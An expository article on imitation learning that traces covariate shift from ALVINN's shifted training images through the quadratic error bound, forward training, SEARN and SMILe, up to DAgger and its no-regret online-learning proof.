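# Dataset aggregation and closed-loop training samples in imitation learning, from DAgger to Data as Demonstrator

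## Why a policy trained only on expert data goes wrong

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying recorded behaviour. A car can learn to steer from a log of human driving, or a game-playing program can learn from the moves of a stronger player. Engineers use it when people can show a behaviour more easily than they can write it down as rules. Its simplest form treats the log as ordinary training data. The well-known weakness of this approach is that the model trains on situations the demonstrator reached but must act in situations its own errors produce.

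*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed dataset aggregation, usually shortened to DAgger. In DAgger, one runs the model, asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations the model gets into, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Data as Demonstrator, a method from 2014 to 2015, applies the same idea to models that predict sequences, where the recording itself supplies the corrections. Both methods address a failure that can be described precisely with the example of a van on a road.

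### The setting

A state is the information the system has at a given moment, an action is what it does next, and a policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is a policy that Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s to drive the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which the state was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and the action was a steering direction. The network had five hidden units, and the steering direction was read from a row of 30 output units that ran from sharp left to sharp right. Five minutes of training was enough, during which a person drove at about four miles per hour and the network learned from pairs of current image and current steering direction.

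The expert can be a person, a scripted controller or an already trained policy, as Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in states the expert visited, without letting the policy act in the environment during training.

The notation follows Ross and colleagues. The learner's policy is $\pi$, the expert's is $\pi^*$, and a task lasts $T$ steps, its horizon. Each action in each state has an immediate cost between 0 and 1. For the van, the cost is 1 for every step spent off the road and 0 otherwise. The total cost $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of these costs over the $T$ steps when $\pi$ is in control. The induced state distribution $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that $\pi$ meets when it is in control, averaged over the $T$ steps. An expert who keeps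 to the middle of the lane induces a different distribution of camera images than a policy that weaves.

Usually nobody has specified the true cost of each moment of driving, so the learner minimises a surrogate loss $\ell(s,\pi)$, which measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the two choose different actions and 0 when they agree. A policy can often disagree with the expert without incurring a high cost. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* gives the example of an expert who picks at random between two equally good actions in every state. A deterministic copy of this expert has an error rate of at least one half but still performs perfectly.

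Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

$$E_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

whereas the policy one wants minimises

$$E_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The two expressions differ only in a subscript, but in the lower one the policy determines both the loss and the inputs on which the loss is measured. When the dynamics are unknown, we cannot compute $d_\pi$ and can only sample from it by running the policy. The objective is also not convex in the policy, even when the loss is, so the usual guarantees of easy optimisation no longer apply.

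### What breaks when outputs change later inputs

Supervised learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption). This is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because a wrong label doesn't affect which photograph comes next. The assumption fails for the van, because each steering decision affects the next image. If the network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road shifted to the right. The expert's log contains few such images, so the network is more likely to err again, and another error would make the following image even less like those in the log.

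The loss of independence is the lesser trouble. Consecutive images from one drive do resemble each other, but Syed and Schapire point out that the states at step $t$ of many separate demonstrations are independent samples of what the expert sees at step $t$. One can therefore get an honest estimate of the learner's accuracy, and it will be an estimate for the expert's states. What fails is the sameness of the two distributions. This gap between training states and the states that a model's own rollouts reach is distribution shift, or covariate shift in much of the literature. (A rollout is a run in which the model acts step by step, each output shaping the next input.)

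*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) uses a car in a video game to rule out the more ordinary explanations for why a policy trained only on expert data fails. A linear map from screen image to steering angle was adequate for the task, so the model was not too simple. Error on held-out expert data was close to training error, so the model had not overfitted. The car still came off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of further expert data fixed this. Collecting images of every position the car could be in would not work either, because there are far too many, and perhaps no policy in the chosen class fits them all. Learning normally requires a policy that does well on the inputs that actually arise, and here those inputs depend on the policy.

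### Pomerleau's shifted images

Pomerleau noticed the problem two decades before anyone proved a bound on it. In *ALVINN*, he trained the first version of the network on 1,200 artificial road scenes with the road in varied positions, and remarked that a network learning from live driving must also see how to return to the road centre after a mistake. When he moved to live driving, the problem appeared at once, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and the network never sees a recovery.

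In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau generated the missing states in software. He rejected having the driver swerve on purpose because somebody would have to switch learning off during each swerve away from the centre and on again for the return, and because swerving in traffic is dangerous. In the 1991 scheme, the program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, moving nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. Each real image thus gave 15 training examples. The program also corrected the steering label for each shifted image, choosing the arc that would bring the displaced van to the point the person had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead.

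Pomerleau tested three networks on a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path. The network trained on raw images alone soon drove off the right side. Pomerleau attributed this to the network overlearning the long right turn that ended its training stretch, rather than to distribution shift. A network trained with transformed images stayed on the path, on average 28.9 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. Adding a buffer of earlier images, so that recent ones did not dominate, brought these figures to 2.7 cm and 14.8 cm. The test is good evidence that more varied training data helps, but it does not isolate the value of training on recoveries.

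Invented states also caused a problem. Shifting an image leaves a strip at the edge that the camera never saw. An early method of filling the strip smeared the lane marking sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which no real road has. A more realistic fill cut the average error on 100 real images from 3.5 output units to 2.2. Invented states therefore have to look like the ones the policy will meet. Pomerleau could produce such states because he knew the camera's geometry and had a simple model of how people steer, and he found a suitable range of shifts by trial. For most tasks neither model is available, so later methods get the states by running the policy.

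### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a size on the damage. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Then, for any cost between 0 and 1 per step,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be about $T\varepsilon$. The additional factor of $T$ follows from a short argument about when the first mistake occurs.

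Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Imagine two vans that start in the same place and meet the same chance events, one with the expert at the wheel and the other under the learned policy. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy would disagree with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$ over the $T$ steps, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until the policy first deviates, the two vans are in identical states. Its first mistake can therefore fall at step $t$ only if it disagrees with the expert in the expert's own state at that step, which has probability at most $e_t$. From then on, assume the worst: the learner pays 1 at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps and the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake,

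$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. Syed and Schapire get the same quadratic dependence on $T$ by considering whole runs. At most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of the expert's runs contain a step where the learner would disagree with the expert, and each such run can lose at most $T$. For experts who randomise, their guarantee is weaker, with $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in place of $\varepsilon$, unless the expert is close to optimal.

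Assuming the worst after the first mistake is too pessimistic for a van that has drifted half a metre. Whether better methods can improve on the bound depends on recoverability, which is how much one wrong action can increase the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Theoretical work since 2020 has revised the quadratic analysis for some settings. Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, roughly the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the literal number of decisions.

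The bound is also uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, because no policy's total cost can exceed $T$. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so it made 1,500 decisions in a minute of driving. If each decision counts as one step, the bound for that minute is informative only if the network disagreed with the driver on fewer than one image in 1,500.

Still, nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some problems attain it. In one that Ross and Bagnell constructed, the cloned policy's expected cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$, the same as for a policy that matches the expert with probability $1-\varepsilon T$ and otherwise incurs the maximum cost $T$. Suppose the van takes a wrong fork at its first decision in 10% of runs and never gets back, and in the other runs copies the expert perfectly for all 100 steps. Its error rate on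 the expert's states is only 0.1%, but its expected cost is 10 steps off the road, which equals $T^2\varepsilon$.

### Small errors in a long sequence

Errors spread evenly over a sequence do nearly as much harm as one disastrous early error. Kääriäinen showed this in 2006 for sequence prediction, and Vodrahalli's 2017 lecture notes, *Imitation Learning*, illustrate the mechanism with a button game. In each round, a player sees a picture of 0 or 1 and must press button 0 or button 1. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, a picture of 0 means the right button is the same as in the previous round, and a picture of 1 means it is the other button. An expert who never errs can work out the answer from the picture and the last button pressed, and a learner who copies the expert will do the same.

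Now let the learner slip with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round and apply the rule correctly otherwise. After one slip its last press is wrong, so the correct rule gives a wrong answer in the next round, and in the one after that, until a second slip happens to cancel the first. The learner is wrong in round $t$ exactly when it has slipped an odd number of times. If $p_t$ is the probability of this, then

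$$p_t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0,$$

which gives $p_t = \tfrac12\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$. Summing over $T$ rounds yields the count that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of a wrong answer is 1% in round 1, about 9% in round 10, 32% in round 50 and 43% in round 100. The expected number of mistakes over 100 rounds is about 28.7. It would be 1 if somebody corrected the learner's last press before every round.

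| Rounds $T$ | Expected mistakes, every input correct | Expected mistakes on its own outputs | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

While $T\varepsilon$ is small, the count grows almost with the square of $T$. As $T\varepsilon$ grows, the count approaches half of all rounds, the same as blind guessing. The van went wrong partly because strange images made further errors more likely. Here the slip rate never changes and the learner's rule is right throughout. All the damage comes from rounds in which the learner's last press differs from the right one, and the expert's record contains no such rounds.

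### Acting and predicting

Behaviour cloning trains a model open-loop, with every input taken from recorded data, but uses it closed-loop, where the model's outputs affect its later inputs. Held-out error on expert data is also measured open-loop, which is why Bagnell's game car could do well on that measure and still leave the track several times a lap.

In the button game, each answer feeds into the next. The same is true of any autoregressive model, meaning one that predicts a sequence element by element from the elements before it. The sequence so far corresponds to the state, the next element to the action, and the recording to the expert. Training such a model to predict each element from the true preceding ones is called teacher forcing, and it corresponds to behaviour cloning. Papers on text and video often call the resulting distribution shift exposure bias. Suppose a model forecasts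 the van's path instead of steering it. If it places the van ten centimetres too far left at one step, it must forecast the next step from a position the van never occupied.

A driver in the passenger seat can correct the policy by saying how to steer from the wrong side of the lane, but a recording contains only the one drive that took place.

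## The first methods that trained on the learner's own states, 2009 to 2010

Each round of training on a driver's corrections changes the policy, and therefore the states in which it will next need correcting. Around 2010, researchers found three ways to control that change: SEARN, forward training and SMILe. SEARN came first, but forward training is the simplest.

### Forward training

In forward training, Ross and Bagnell gave every time step its own policy. The distribution of states at step 5 depends only on steps 1 to 4, so it is fixed once the first four policies are trained.

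Bagnell explains the procedure using the example of a driver. The first step is to record the camera image and the driver's steering at the first moment of many drives, and train a policy $\pi_1$ on those pairs. In a new set of drives, $\pi_1$ makes the first decision and then the driver takes the wheel. The driver's second decisions, made in states that $\pi_1$ produced, are the training data for $\pi_2$. Next, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ drive the first two steps, the driver's third decisions are used to train $\pi_3$, and so on up to $\pi_T$. In the pseudocode that Attia and Dayan (2018) give in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, the expert is the policy for all $T$ steps at the start, and iteration $i$ replaces it only at step $i$, so no step uses the expert after $T$ iterations.

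If $\pi_1$ tends to steer too far left, the driver's steering at step 2 corrects for it, so $\pi_2$ learns to recover from real examples. Pomerleau had to generate such examples in software. Each policy is also used on the same distribution of inputs it was trained on, as supervised learning theory requires.

### Replacing the expert one step at a time

Ross and colleagues proved the guarantee in a form that applies to any policy with a small loss on its own states, however one trained it. Let

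$$\varepsilon = E_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

where $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss or a loss that is never smaller. This $\varepsilon$ is an average over the learner's states, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behaviour cloning was an average over the expert's.

Let $Q^*_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ steps left and letting the expert do the rest. Recoverability is a number $u$ such that

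$$Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*) \le u$$

for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state $s$ the learner can reach at that step. In words, one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The theorem is that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof goes from the expert to the learner through a chain of hybrids. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the others. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the expert, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner, and the gap between them is the sum of the gaps between neighbours:

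$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$

Compare two neighbours. In both, the learner drives up to step $t-1$, so both reach step $t$ with the same distribution of states, and it is the learner's distribution $d^t_\pi$. At step $t$ the learner acts in one and the expert in the other. From step $t+1$ the expert drives in both. The gap is therefore

$$E_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\left[Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi) - Q^*_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*)\right].$$

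If the learner and expert choose the same action in $s$, the difference inside the brackets is zero. If they choose different actions, it is at most $u$. The probability that they differ is at most the expected loss at step $t$, so the gap at that step is at most $u$ times that loss. The losses over the $T$ steps add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the total gap is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

The argument is an exact equality up to the point where $u$ enters. Its general form is the performance difference lemma, which *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) credits to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

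The proof for behaviour cloning assumed the worst after the learner's first mistake, because an error rate on the expert's states gives no information about unfamiliar ones. Here $\varepsilon$ includes the loss on the unfamiliar states the learner reaches, so each mistake reduces performance only by as much as the expert would lose in recovering from it.

### How much recoverability matters

If $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner disagrees with the expert once per run on average. The extra cost is then at most 2 if $u = 2$, and at most 100 if $u = T = 100$, which is as weak as the bound for behaviour cloning. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, then $u = 1$ and the extra cost is at most 1.

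For the van that takes a wrong fork at its first decision in 10% of runs, $u$ depends on how well the expert could recover from the wrong turn. If no road leads back, the expert could not recover, so $u = 100$. The van disagrees with the expert at 0.1% of steps on its own states, so $uT\varepsilon = 100 \times 100 \times 0.001 = 10$, which is exactly its expected cost. If a side road leads back to the route, and a wrong turn followed by expert driving costs 5 steps, then $u = 5$. The bound then falls to 0.5, but only if the learner takes the side road too. If it drives past, it disagrees with the expert there and $\varepsilon$ goes up. Forward training gives the learner examples of the side road, unlike behaviour cloning.

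According to Ross and colleagues, $u$ is small and does not grow with $T$ if, after a mistake by the learner, the expert returns within a few steps to the states it would normally visit. Suppose a driver needs two seconds to bring a van back onto the road. At ALVINN's 25 decisions a second, $u$ is about 50. For a minute of driving, $T$ is 1,500, so $uT\varepsilon$ is one-thirtieth of $T^2\varepsilon$ for the same $\varepsilon$.

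The button game from the previous section has a less obvious recoverability problem. If the expert works out each answer from the picture and the last button pressed, one slip by the learner makes the expert get every later round wrong, so $u$ is 100 in a 100-round game. If the expert reads from an answer sheet instead, a slip leads to only one wrong answer and $u = 1$. But the learner still sees only the picture and its own last press, and its error rate on its own states, measured against the answer sheet, is 28.7% rather than 1%. The better expert lowers $u$ but raises $\varepsilon$, and the learner averages 28.7 mistakes with either expert. Training on the learner's own states doesn't help when the state lacks the information needed to recover.

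Recoverability is also a worst case over all states the learner can reach, so one dangerous stretch of road can determine $u$ for the whole drive. Ross and Bagnell's *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a road near the edge of a cliff, where a method that counts all disagreements with the driver equally does not distinguish the fatal ones.

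### SEARN

Forward training requires $T$ separate policies. Each drive yields only one example for the policy being trained, because the states after the expert takes over are no longer the learner's. With 1,000 examples per policy, a minute of ALVINN's driving would need 1.5 million drives averaging half a minute, or about 12,500 hours, whereas ALVINN itself trained in five minutes. Training also cannot stop early, because the steps without a policy still need the expert, and for a task with no fixed length it never ends.

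The alternative is to train one policy for all steps and change it slowly. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, had already built such a method, SEARN (a contraction of "search" and "learn"), for structured prediction, which means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as the letters of a handwritten word or the part of speech of every word in a sentence. SEARN turns this into a sequence of $T$ decisions, each of which can depend on the input and all earlier decisions. The state is the input together with the output so far.

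The expert in SEARN is an initial policy that looks up the training labels. If the output so far contains a mistake, the policy picks the action that leads to the best output still possible. It is available only for training data, so the learned policy has to replace it completely.

Each iteration begins by running the current policy $h$ on every training example. Suppose it misreads the first letter of "queen" as a "g". The next state then has "g" as the previous letter, and a classifier trained on this state learns to find the "u" even after a misread "q". At each state on the path, SEARN tries every possible action, lets $h$ complete the output and measures the final loss. The cost of an action is its expected loss minus that of the best action. For an eight-letter word that makes 8 times 26, or 208, completions. A learning algorithm then trains a new classifier $h'$ to choose actions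 of low cost, and SEARN mixes it into the policy:

$$h \leftarrow \beta h' + (1-\beta)h.$$

At each decision, the mixed policy follows $h'$ with probability $\beta$ and the old $h$ otherwise. SEARN iterates until the initial policy has almost no weight left, then removes it and rescales the remaining weights.

The step $\beta$ has to be small because SEARN measured the costs with the old policy finishing the job. If $h'$ makes exactly one decision in a run, that measurement is right. If it makes two or more, the second falls in a state for which nobody measured anything, and the proof assumes the largest possible loss $c_{\max}$. This happens with probability at most $\tfrac12 T^2\beta^2$, so one iteration worsens the loss $L$ by a limited amount:

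$$L(h^{\text{new}}) \le L(h) + T\beta\,\ell + \tfrac12 T^2\beta^2 c_{\max},$$

where $\ell$ is the average cost of the choices $h'$ makes. Getting rid of the initial policy takes about $(2/\beta)\ln T$ iterations. Over that many, the middle terms add up to $2T\ln T$ times the average $\ell$, whatever $\beta$ is. The last terms add up to $T^2\beta\ln T\,c_{\max}$, and $\beta = 1/T^3$ shrinks this to $(\ln T/T)\,c_{\max}$. The number of iterations is then $2T^3\ln T$, or about 9.2 million for $T = 100$.

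Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic. The proof assumes that each new classifier always disagrees with the old policy, but in practice it rarely does after the first round. They chose $\beta$ at each iteration by testing on separate development data, and used the same test to decide when to stop.

The proof adapts an earlier one from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards rather than examples. The earlier proof is in Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper on small random steps, the first entry in *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an annotated list of results that turn reinforcement learning into classification or regression. Their steps lead towards a good policy, while SEARN starts from a perfect or nearly perfect policy and tries to lose as little performance as possible as it moves away.

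SEARN handles the cliff well because it gives each action its own cost, and an action that ends in disaster gets a high one. It estimates these costs by trying each action, which is practical for words in a computer's memory but not for a van. With 30 steering directions and 100 steps, one drive would require 3,000 more. Someone would have to return the van to the right starting state for each of them, and a half-trained policy would then drive it.

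### SMILe

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), the second method Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, keeps the slow random mixing but no longer requires trying every action. The expert only has to name the right action in each state the current policy visits.

Training starts with $\pi_0$, which always asks the expert and does what the expert says. At iteration $n$ one runs $\pi_{n-1}$, records the expert's actions in the states it reaches, trains a policy $\hat\pi_n$ to copy them, and updates the mixture:

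$$\pi_n = \pi_{n-1} + w_n\,(\hat\pi_n - \pi_0), \qquad w_n = \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}.$$

Iteration $n$ moves probability $w_n$ from the expert to the new policy, so the expert's share after $n$ iterations is $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first three policies get 10%, 9% and 8.1% of the decisions, and the expert keeps 72.9%. To stop there, one removes the expert and rescales the three shares to 36.9%, 33.2% and 29.9%. One can stop this way after any iteration, which forward training doesn't allow.

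The expert can be removed safely only when its share is tiny. After $N$ iterations, a run of $T$ steps calls on the expert at least once with probability at most $T(1-\alpha)^N$. With $N = (2/\alpha)\ln T$ this is at most $1/T$, and since a run costs at most $T$, removing the expert adds at most 1 to the expected cost. Ross and colleagues report that with $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$ and $N$ of order $T^2\log T$, the extra cost grows almost linearly in $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for some classes of problem.

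With such an $\alpha$, the learned policies replace the expert very slowly. For $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 1/T^2$, the first learned policy makes one decision in 10,000, so the expert still makes every decision in 99 out of 100 runs in the second iteration. The expert's share doesn't fall to half until about iteration 6,900. In the table, the step sizes are exactly $1/T^2$ for SMILe and $1/T^3$ for SEARN, and 1,500 steps is again a minute of ALVINN's driving.

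| Steps $T$ | Forward training, $T$ | SMILe, $2T^2\ln T$ | SEARN, $2T^3\ln T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 461 | 4,605 |
| 100 | 100 | 92,000 | 9.2 million |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 33 million | 49 billion |

These are worst-case figures, and larger steps can work. Ross and Bagnell reported improved play in a kart-racing game and in Mario Bros. with their two methods, and the later comparisons with DAgger used far fewer iterations than these figures would require.

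The random mixture is a problem at any step size. Ross and colleagues object that some policies in it are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, either would be fine alone, but a van that chooses between them at random 25 times a second may hit the obstacle. The weights make this worse, because the oldest policies have the largest shares. The policies trained by the time the expert's share falls to half keep the other half permanently. So at least half of the finished controller's decisions come from policies trained while the expert was still making most of the decisions, on states close to the expert's own.

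The finished controller must also store all of its policies. Attia and Dayan note that each SEARN classifier trains only on data from its own iteration. The same is true of SMILe, so no policy trains on the expert's answers from other rounds.

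## DAgger and the reduction to no-regret online learning, 2011

DAgger keeps the expert's labels from every round and retrains on all of them, so the final controller is a single deterministic policy.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues wrote DAgger as a short loop:

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In iteration $i$, put the policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ in control. At each step the expert decides with probability $\beta_i$, and the learned policy decides otherwise.
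3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more rollouts of $T$ steps.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in every state of those rollouts, which gives the batch $\mathcal D_i = \{(s,\pi^*(s))\}$.
5. Add $\mathcal D_i$ to $\mathcal D$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal D$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ iterations, return the learned policy that does best on validation, meaning under its own control.

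In step 4 the expert labels every state, whether the expert or the network chose the action there. If the network steers the van towards the verge, the driver gives the steering angle that would bring it back. That angle goes into the dataset, but the van follows the network's angle, so the next image shows the result of the network's mistake.

The first round usually sets $\beta_1 = 1$. The expert then chooses every action, so $\hat\pi_2$ is the behaviour-cloning policy and $\hat\pi_1$ does not have to be specified. In later rounds the expert's share can decay, for example as $\beta_i = 0.5^{i-1}$. The expert keeps some control because the first few policies have seen little data and make many mistakes, so they reach states that later policies will never visit. The simplest version sets $\beta_i = 0$ from the second iteration on and has no parameters apart from those of the supervised learner.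 For the theory, it is enough that the average of the $\beta_i$ tends to zero.

In the simplest version of DAgger, with batches of equal size, the expert's own driving makes up the whole dataset after one iteration, half of it after two, and a twentieth after twenty. DAgger keeps every batch, so if the policy learns in iteration 3 to recover from drifting left, those examples are still in the training set in iteration 20, when the policy may be drifting right.

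### Online learning and regret

The analysis treats this loop as a case of online learning, the subject of Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). In each round, an online learner commits to a choice. It then sees a loss function that scores every choice it could have made, pays the loss of its own choice and goes on to the next round. The loss functions may come from any source, even an opponent. Since there is no fixed distribution on which to measure expected loss, the standard of comparison is the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ and loss functions $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_N$, the average regret is

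$$\gamma_N = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i) \;-\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies the learner can choose from. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret tends to zero as $N$ grows. Low regret doesn't mean low loss. If the learner's average loss is 0.42 and the best fixed policy averages 0.40, the regret is only 0.02, but both are doing badly.

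The simplest online learner is Follow-The-Leader, which picks whichever choice has the smallest total loss so far. To see that DAgger is an instance of it, let each iteration be a round and define the loss function of round $i$ as

$$\ell_i(\pi) = E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Here $\pi_i$ determines which states are visited, and $\pi$ is the policy evaluated in them. *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* (2018) makes these two roles explicit by writing the loss as a function of two policies. In step 6, DAgger chooses the policy with the lowest average loss over all the states collected so far. With batches of equal size, that average is $\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}\ell_j(\pi)$ up to sampling error, so the retrained policy is the leader.

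When the expert takes none of the actions during data collection, the loss in round $i$ is $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$, the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ on the states it reaches itself. This is the $\varepsilon$ in the bound $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$. Minimising it directly is hard because changing the policy also changes the states. Each DAgger iteration instead holds the states fixed while it fits the policy, then collects new states. The no-regret guarantee holds however the loss functions are generated, so the analysis needs no model of how the states depend on the policy.

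### Why the losses need to be convex

Follow-The-Leader is not always a no-regret learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two choices, A and B, in which whichever one Follow-The-Leader picks has loss 1 that round and the other has loss 0. It starts with A and loses 1. B now leads, so it switches to B and loses 1 again. The totals are then equal, so it returns to A and the cycle repeats. After $n$ rounds it has lost $n$, while either fixed choice would have lost about $n/2$, so its average regret stays at about one half. An opponent can do the same to any deterministic learner.

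One new loss can flip the leader from A to B. This cannot happen if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that each curves upwards in the policy's parameters at least as fast as a parabola of curvature $\alpha$. Suppose a policy is a single steering angle and the loss is the squared difference from the expert's angle. The leader is then the average of all the expert's angles so far, and the hundredth angle moves it by only one hundredth of the difference between that angle and the previous average.

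*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* contains a short proof for the general case. Let $L_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ loss functions. Since $\hat\pi_{n+1}$ minimises $L_n$, the total regret is exactly

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[L_n(\hat\pi_n) - L_n(\hat\pi_{n+1})\right].$$

Each bracket is the amount by which the old leader falls short of the new one after loss $n$ has come in. The old leader minimised the first $n-1$ losses, so only the newest loss contributes any slope at that point, and the slope is at most some constant $G$. The sum $L_n$ has curvature of at least $n\alpha$. A function with that curvature and a slope of at most $G$ is at most $G^2/(2n\alpha)$ above its minimum. Adding up $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N \le 1+\ln N$ gives

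$$\gamma_N \le \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

The last factor is 0.20 after 20 iterations, 0.056 after 100 and 0.008 after 1,000.

### The proof of the guarantee

If the expert shares the driving, the loss functions describe the states of the mixture $\pi_i$, whereas the goal is a low loss on the states of $\hat\pi_i$ alone. Ross and colleagues bounded the difference first. The expert makes no decision at all in a $T$-step run with probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$, and in such runs the mixture behaves exactly like $\hat\pi_i$. Let $d$ be the distribution of states in the other runs. Then

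$$d_{\pi_i} = (1-\beta_i)^T d_{\hat\pi_i} + \left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right)d.$$

Measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all states, which gives at most 2. Subtracting $d_{\hat\pi_i}$ from both sides,

$$\|d_{\pi_i}-d_{\hat\pi_i}\|_1 = \left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right)\|d-d_{\hat\pi_i}\|_1 \le 2\left(1-(1-\beta_i)^T\right) \le 2T\beta_i.$$

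The last step uses $(1-\beta)^T \ge 1-T\beta$. The bound improves on the trivial value of 2 only when the expert's share is below $1/T$, meaning that the expert makes fewer than one decision per run on average. If no loss exceeds $\ell_{\max}$, the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ is at most $2\ell_{\max}\min(1,T\beta_i)$ higher on its own states than on the mixture's states.

The rest takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
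\min_i E_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)] &\le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\hat\pi_i)]\\
&\le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)+2\ell_{\max}\min(1,T\beta_i)\right]\\
&\le \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N+\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^N\beta_i\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The best policy in the sequence is no worse than the average one, which gives the first line. The distance bound gives the second. In the third, the definition of regret replaces the average loss by $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$, where

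$$\varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

is the loss of the best single policy in hindsight on the states from all $N$ iterations. The number $n_\beta$ counts the early iterations in which the expert's share is above $1/T$, assuming that the share never rises.

The final term is the penalty for letting the expert help collect the data. With $\beta_i=0.5^{i-1}$, $T=100$ and $\ell_{\max}=1$, the expert's share is $0.5^6\approx0.0156$ in iteration 7, which is above $1/T=0.01$, and about 0.0078 in iteration 8, so $n_\beta=7$. The shares from iteration 8 on add up to at most 0.0156, or 1.56 after multiplying by $T$. The penalty is therefore about $2\times(7+1.56)/N = 17.1/N$. The same calculation for other schedules gives the following.

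| Expert's share $\beta_i$ | Share in iteration 5 | Penalty | Iterations until the penalty is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | 0% | $2/N$ | 200 |
| $0.5^{i-1}$ | 6.3% | $17.1/N$ | about 1,700 |
| $0.9^{i-1}$ | 65.6% | $107.4/N$ | about 10,700 |

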